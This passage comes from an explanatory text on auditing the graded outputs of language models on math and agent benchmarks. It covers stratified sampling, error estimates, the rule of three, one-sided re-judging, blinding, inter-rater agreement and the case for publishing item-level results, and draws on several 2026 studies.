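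When a problem has been given new numbers, an auditor can search the outputs marked wrong for values from the original. If the triangle now has legs 16 and 10 and the model writes that the hypotenuse is 26, as in the original, it has probably recalled that problem. If it writes $\sqrt{356}$ and rounds the cosine to 0.848, the checker is at fault for marking the answer wrong.

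## How to audit a sample of outputs

Reading one output carefully can take ten minutes, so an auditor with thousands of outputs has to choose which ones to read. A random sample of a few hundred is enough to estimate how many of the outputs have both a right answer and sound reasoning. If the sample isn't random, the error in that estimate can be larger than the difference between the models being compared.

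### An estimate from two groups

Suppose a checker accepts 600 of a model's 1,000 outputs and rejects the other 400. An auditor reads 100 outputs picked at random from each group and finds a right answer with sound reasoning in 88 of the 100 accepted outputs and 15 of the 100 rejected ones. The checker may have rejected those 15 because the answer was outside the answer box or in a form it couldn't match.

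Each group counts in proportion to its size, so the estimated share of outputs with a right answer and sound reasoning is

$$0.6\times0.88+0.4\times0.15=58.8\%.$$

The standard error combines the sampling error of the two groups:

$$\sqrt{0.6^2\times\frac{0.88\times0.12}{100}+0.4^2\times\frac{0.15\times0.85}{100}}\approx 2.4\text{ points}.$$

A 95% interval therefore runs from about 54% to 64%.

The formula uses each group's share of the outputs, not the total number, so the same 200 readings would give the same standard error if the model had written 100,000 outputs and the checker had accepted 60,000. With only 1,000 outputs, the standard error would be slightly smaller, at 2.2 points, because the auditor would have read a fifth of them. Halving the standard error takes four times as many readings.

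Sampling the groups separately also saves work. If the auditor drew 200 outputs at random from all 1,000, the standard error would be 3.5 points, and the auditor would have to read about 415 outputs to reduce it to 2.4.

The same readings can give quite different results if the auditor uses only some of them or weights them wrongly.

| How the auditor uses the readings | Result, % |
|---|---|
| Ignores them and reports the checker's score | 60.0 |
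| Corrects only the rejected group | 66.0 |
| Corrects only the accepted group | 52.8 |
| Divides all 103 sound outputs by the 200 read | 51.5 |
| Corrects both groups and weights them by size | 58.8 |

The checker's score is close to the best estimate only because its errors nearly cancel. About 72 accepted outputs fail the audit, and about 60 rejected ones pass it. Dividing the 103 passes by the 200 readings underestimates accuracy because rejected outputs make up half of the readings but only two fifths of all outputs.

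An audit of 200 outputs from each model can expose a misleading score, but it is too small to rank two similar models. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a 5-point gain could easily be chance. Reading both models' outputs on the same problems usually reduces this error, as it does when comparing accuracy.

When a benchmark has several outputs per problem, the error calculation should treat the problem as the unit, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes on a problem. If an auditor read four outputs for each of 25 problems, and the four always shared the same fault, the 100 readings would give only as much information as 25. Yang and Hou account for this by resampling whole questions, with all their outputs, when they calculate intervals.

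### When the auditor finds no faults

If all 100 accepted outputs had been sound, the formula would give that group a standard error of zero, wrongly implying that the other 500 were certain to be sound too. The auditor can instead calculate how many faulty outputs the sample could plausibly have missed. If a share $p$ of the group is faulty, the chance that 100 randomly chosen outputs include no faulty ones is $(1-p)^{100}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 3%.

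In general, if $n$ randomly chosen outputs contain no faults, the 95% upper limit on the fault rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. In the example, up to 18 of the 600 accepted outputs could still be faulty. Lowering the limit to 1% requires reading 300 outputs without finding a fault.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied the rule of three to their own answer checker in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*. The checker and a small judge model graded 400 responses, and the judge never rejected an answer that the checker had accepted. They concluded that the checker's false-positive rate was at most 3/400, or 0.75%.

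This figure is a share of all 400 responses, of which the checker accepted only 217. As a share of accepted answers, the limit is 3/217, or 1.4%. The judge also accepted 59 answers that the checker had rejected, and this leniency makes its approval weak evidence that the 217 were right. The rule of three doesn't account for faults that a reader misses.

### Re-judging only the rejected outputs

Yang and Hou's *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* shows how much a partial re-check can change a comparison. They collected 2,550 outputs from three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models, all with thinking disabled, on 150 MATH problems and 150 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge.

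They recorded how each output had ended before anyone judged its answer.

| Outputs at a limit of 2,048 tokens | Total | Cut off without an answer | Cut off after an answer | Ended normally without a readable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH | 450 | 49 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 300 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen, ARC-Challenge | 450 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, ARC-Challenge | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

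On MATH, the Qwen models ran out of tokens without an answer in 10.9% of outputs and the DeepSeek models in 1.7%. The 9.2-point difference has a 95% interval of 5.2 to 13.7 points. The three Qwen models contributed almost equally, with 16, 16 and 17 such outputs.

When Yang and Hou reran the DeepSeek models with a limit of 8,192 tokens, no MATH output ran out of tokens before giving an answer. Five outputs, from four problems, had been cut off at the lower limit. The rule-based checker accepted three of the answers that replaced them and rejected two. Yang and Hou did not rerun Qwen on MATH with the higher limit, so we don't know how many of the 49 would have been correct. The counts are also weak evidence about the same models with thinking enabled, which would hit a 2,048-token limit far more often.

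A rule-based checker accepted 82.9% of the Qwen outputs on MATH and 75.0% of the DeepSeek outputs at the 2,048-token limit, so DeepSeek trailed by 7.89 points. Yang and Hou suspected that the checker had rejected many correct answers. They sent 70 rejected DeepSeek outputs and 24 rejected Qwen outputs to three judge models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and LongCat-2.0. They rescored an output as correct only if all three judges approved its answer. After the rescoring, DeepSeek led by 6.89 points.

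Re-checking only rejected outputs can raise a score but never lower it. Here it could have raised DeepSeek's score by up to 23.3 points and Qwen's by up to 5.3. The published results imply that the judges approved 53 of the 70 DeepSeek answers and 13 of the 24 Qwen answers, which brought the scores to 92.7% and 85.8%.

Yang and Hou attribute the reversal to the selection and the judging together, and they don't claim that it shows which models are better. Unequal selection seems to have mattered less than the counts of 70 and 24 suggest. The counts differ mainly because the checker had rejected far more of DeepSeek's finished answers. The judges received every rejected DeepSeek output except the five cut off without an answer, and the same rule would have added only four Qwen outputs. Even if all four were correct, DeepSeek would still lead by 6.0 points.

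A more serious gap is that nobody re-judged the outputs the checker had accepted, 225 from DeepSeek and 373 from Qwen. If 21 of DeepSeek's 225 were wrong and all of Qwen's were right, DeepSeek's lead would disappear. Rule-based checkers seldom accept that many wrong answers, so DeepSeek probably had more right answers at this limit. A random sample of accepted outputs from each group would have tested this.

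Recording how outputs ended helps explain DeepSeek's lead. Among outputs that were not cut off before an answer, Qwen got 386 of 401 right (96.3%) and DeepSeek got 278 of 295 right (94.2%). DeepSeek therefore led because it finished more often within 2,048 tokens. Qwen's small lead among these outputs may only mean that it left harder problems unfinished.

A one-sided search can also affect which problems stay in a benchmark. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined a test where models act as airline customer-service agents. They used tasks that almost every model failed to write criteria for defective tasks. They then asked judge models whether each result should have counted as correct, without showing them the original score, and checked the tasks by hand.

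The audit found defects in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing these raised the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. The models must therefore have averaged only 1.6% on the removed tasks, as we would expect if most were impossible to pass. But an audit that starts from failures is unlikely to find tasks that are too easy to pass, so 40.0% may be too high.

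### Random and targeted sampling

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) gives practical advice on choosing which logs, the stored records of what a model received and produced, to read. Most of its examples involve agents that use tools, but much of the advice also applies to mathematical outputs.

They recommend starting with some reading, either at random or in places where problems seem likely. In mathematics, an auditor might look at:

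- outputs that ended close to the token limit
- right answers in unusually short outputs
- easy problems that the model failed although it solved harder ones
- problems with mixed results across repeated attempts.

Targeted sampling is the quickest way to find a fault, but it can't show how common the fault is. Even if half of the outputs near the token limit contain repeated text, the share across the whole benchmark may be only 2%. Dubois and colleagues warn that exploration alone isn't rigorous evidence and want a systematic analysis to follow it.

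How much evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that a model sometimes does something dangerous or has memorised a problem. To say how often this happens, the auditor needs a known sampling method and a reader who misses few cases and reports few false ones.

An auditor who sorts outputs into groups before sampling can weight each group's result by its size, as in the two-group estimate. Wang and colleagues did this when they compared their checker with GPT-5.5 on 997 responses. GPT-5.5 accepted 127 answers that the checker had rejected. They sorted these into three groups by the checker's reason for rejecting them and drew a total of 40. Six of the 40 responses ended before giving an answer that anyone could judge, which left 34.

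| Why the checker rejected the answer | Disagreements | Cases judged | Checker or key at fault | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It could not parse the answer | 75 | 22 | 21 | 71.6 |
| It found no boxed answer | 35 | 9 | 1 | 3.9 |
| The answer did not equal the key | 17 | 3 | 2 | 11.3 |
| All reasons | 127 | 34 | 24 | 86.8 |

The checker or the answer key was therefore wrong in about 87 of the 127 disagreements, and GPT-5.5 was wrong in about 40. Most of GPT-5.5's errors came from giving credit to responses that stopped before reaching an answer.

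The formula for the two-group estimate gives the estimate of 87 a standard error of about 7. Nearly half of the variance comes from the smallest group, where the estimate is based on three cases. Reading a few more cases from that group would have reduced the standard error more than reading the same number of additional parsing errors. The audit also covers only disagreements, so it can't detect an error that both graders made.

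Programs that flag suspicious outputs need a similar correction. Suppose a program flags 50 of 1,000 outputs for guessing a pattern without proof, and a reader confirms 40 of them. This measures how reliable the flags are, but not how many guesses the program missed. If the reader then checks a random 100 of the 950 unflagged outputs and finds 4 guesses, the program probably missed about 38 and caught only about half of the total.

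Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling unflagged outputs because keyword searches can miss relevant cases. In their example, they searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find models that refused to do a task, and missed clear refusals that used other words.

### Written criteria and blind reading

Readers need a written definition of each label before they start counting, with examples of what does and doesn't qualify. In a mathematical audit, the definitions have to specify whether a harmless arithmetic slip counts as a fault and how large a step a solution may skip. Dubois and colleagues also suggest adding an "other" category for cases the definitions don't cover, and asking a judge model to quote the passage that supports its label.

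People usually improve criteria while applying them, so they risk testing the criteria on the same cases that shaped them. Dubois and colleagues had a judge model sort refusals into four types, and its labels matched the human ones 99.0% of the time. After reading the results, they widened one definition and compared the new labels with the same validation set. The revision was sensible, but agreement on those cases is no longer a fair estimate of agreement on new ones. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a final test on cases that were not used to write the criteria.

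Dubois and colleagues leave open how large a validation set should be, though they use a quarter of the data in their example. For estimating an error rate, the number of outputs read matters more than the fraction. Reading a quarter of them gives far too few if there are 40 outputs and far more than necessary if there are 100,000.

Blinding means hiding information that could influence a reader. Dubois and colleagues advise hiding the automated label and the result the researchers expect, and presenting the cases in random order. In a comparison of two models, the reader also shouldn't know which one produced an output. Style can reveal the model, especially if only the RL model boxes its answers, but removing names takes almost no effort.

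Wang and colleagues followed this advice for the 34 disagreements. The author who judged them saw the end of the response, the reference answer and a grading note, but not the verdicts from the checker or GPT-5.5. The raters in their larger audit were less well blinded, because they knew that every case was a failure.

### Two readers and chance agreement

In the larger audit, two of the authors reviewed 100 problems that one RL-trained model had failed to solve even with hints. They labeled the cause of each failure as the model, the hints or the scoring, and chose the same label for 67.

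Raw agreement of this kind can be misleading because readers who guess will also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reader uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

The two authors' labels agreed with a kappa of 0.49. Labels from a separate reading of 50 of the problems matched their final labels 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64. This is moderate to good agreement for a difficult judgement, but many individual labels could still be disputed.

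Kappa is most useful when one label is common. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 label failures from all their models, and 74 of the problems it reviewed were also in the human audit. The authors attributed 20 of these 74 failures to scoring or formatting, and GPT-5.5 attributed 15. The two audits agreed on 51 of the 74, or 69%, but two readers applying the labels at random at the same rates would agree on about 64%, so kappa is only 0.14. Only 6 failures were attributed to scoring or formatting in both audits, so the similar totals mostly count different failures.

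High agreement between readers doesn't guarantee that they are right. Both authors had blamed the model for 18 of the 100 failures, but when the team later retested those problems and read the responses, they found defective reference answers in 5 of them. One problem asked for a largest palindrome, and the key gave 4,884 although the right answer was 49,894.

Easy cases can also inflate agreement. Yang and Hou's three judges gave identical labels to 239 of 264 answers, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.851. But 100 of the 264 answers were controls with a known status, which all three judges labelled correctly. On the 164 doubtful answers, which include DeepSeek outputs from the higher token limit, the judges agreed on 139, or 85%. Yang and Hou acknowledge that shared training data could also lead language models to make the same mistakes.

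An audit therefore needs a rule for settling disagreements, chosen before anyone sees the totals. Yang and Hou's judges approved 118 of the doubtful answers if approval had to be unanimous and 134 if a majority was enough. DeepSeek's lead was 6.89 points under either rule, so the choice didn't affect the comparison. The choice could have mattered more in Wang and colleagues' audit, where the rule attributed none of the 33 disagreements to a failure to combine the steps. The 18 cases with that label are therefore only those on which both readers chose it.

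Differences in readers' standards can change the estimate more than sampling error does. Suppose a stricter reader checks the same 200 outputs from the invented audit and finds 80 sound ones in the accepted group and 12 in the rejected group. The estimate falls from 58.8% to 52.8%, a drop of two and a half standard errors. More readings wouldn't settle this, because the readers disagree about what counts as sound. They would do better to discuss the disputed outputs and rewrite the criteria, or to report both figures.

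### Publishing the individual results

Other people can repeat an audit only if they have the outputs. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish results for each problem whenever law and ethics allow. A full record would include the problem, the exact input, the model's settings, its response and the score.

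To show that this is practical, the researchers built an archive called OpenEval. It holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items. Coverage is uneven, ranging from 11 to 252 models per dataset.

Models' scores on individual items can guide auditors to suspicious problems. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between a model's score on that item and its score on the rest of the test. On a good item, models that do well elsewhere are more likely to succeed. On some items in MMLU, the correlation was close to zero or negative, so strong models did no better than weak ones, or did worse. A wrong answer key or an ambiguous question can cause this, so these items are good candidates for a targeted reading. A low correlation doesn't prove that an item is bad, because the item may test a skill that the rest of the test hardly covers.

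The archive also showed a problem that can't be seen in any single output. One set of simple deduction puzzles asks which animal another animal fears. Models' successes and failures fell into three groups, which closely matched whether the correct answer was sheep, wolf, or either mouse or cat. So some of the score differences probably came from a preference for naming certain animals rather than from skill at deduction.

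One objection to publishing such data is cost. The evaluation has already generated the outputs, but someone still has to convert, check and store them. According to the position paper, a shared archive also needs lasting funding. Kirgis and colleagues discuss a further objection, that a fixed budget might be better spent on more samples or tasks than on reading logs. They reply that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs. This is often true for mathematical benchmarks, because extra samples only measure a repeated scoring error more precisely.

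Privacy and ownership are harder to settle. Logs of real users' questions contain personal information, though answers to competition problems rarely do. Some benchmark licences forbid copying, and companies may regard their models' full reasoning as a trade secret. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest.

The most serious objection for mathematics is that published problems can end up in training data. Withholding the problem text doesn't fully prevent this, because a worked solution usually repeats much of the question and gives the answer. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that developers can filter out test material more easily if they know what it contains, but this helps only if they want to filter it. The paper also suggests keeping some problems private, checking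 who requests access, or delaying publication until an evaluation cycle ends, though it concedes that nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards work.

A partial release is often a reasonable compromise. Yang and Hou published the checker's verdict and all three judges' labels for the 164 doubtful answers, but withheld the questions and answers. Outsiders can recalculate DeepSeek's lead under a different voting rule, but they can't check whether the judges were right. Even Yang and Hou can't go back to the full text of the responses from their main Qwen run, which includes all of Qwen's MATH outputs, because they stored only the extracted answers and a digital fingerprint of each response.
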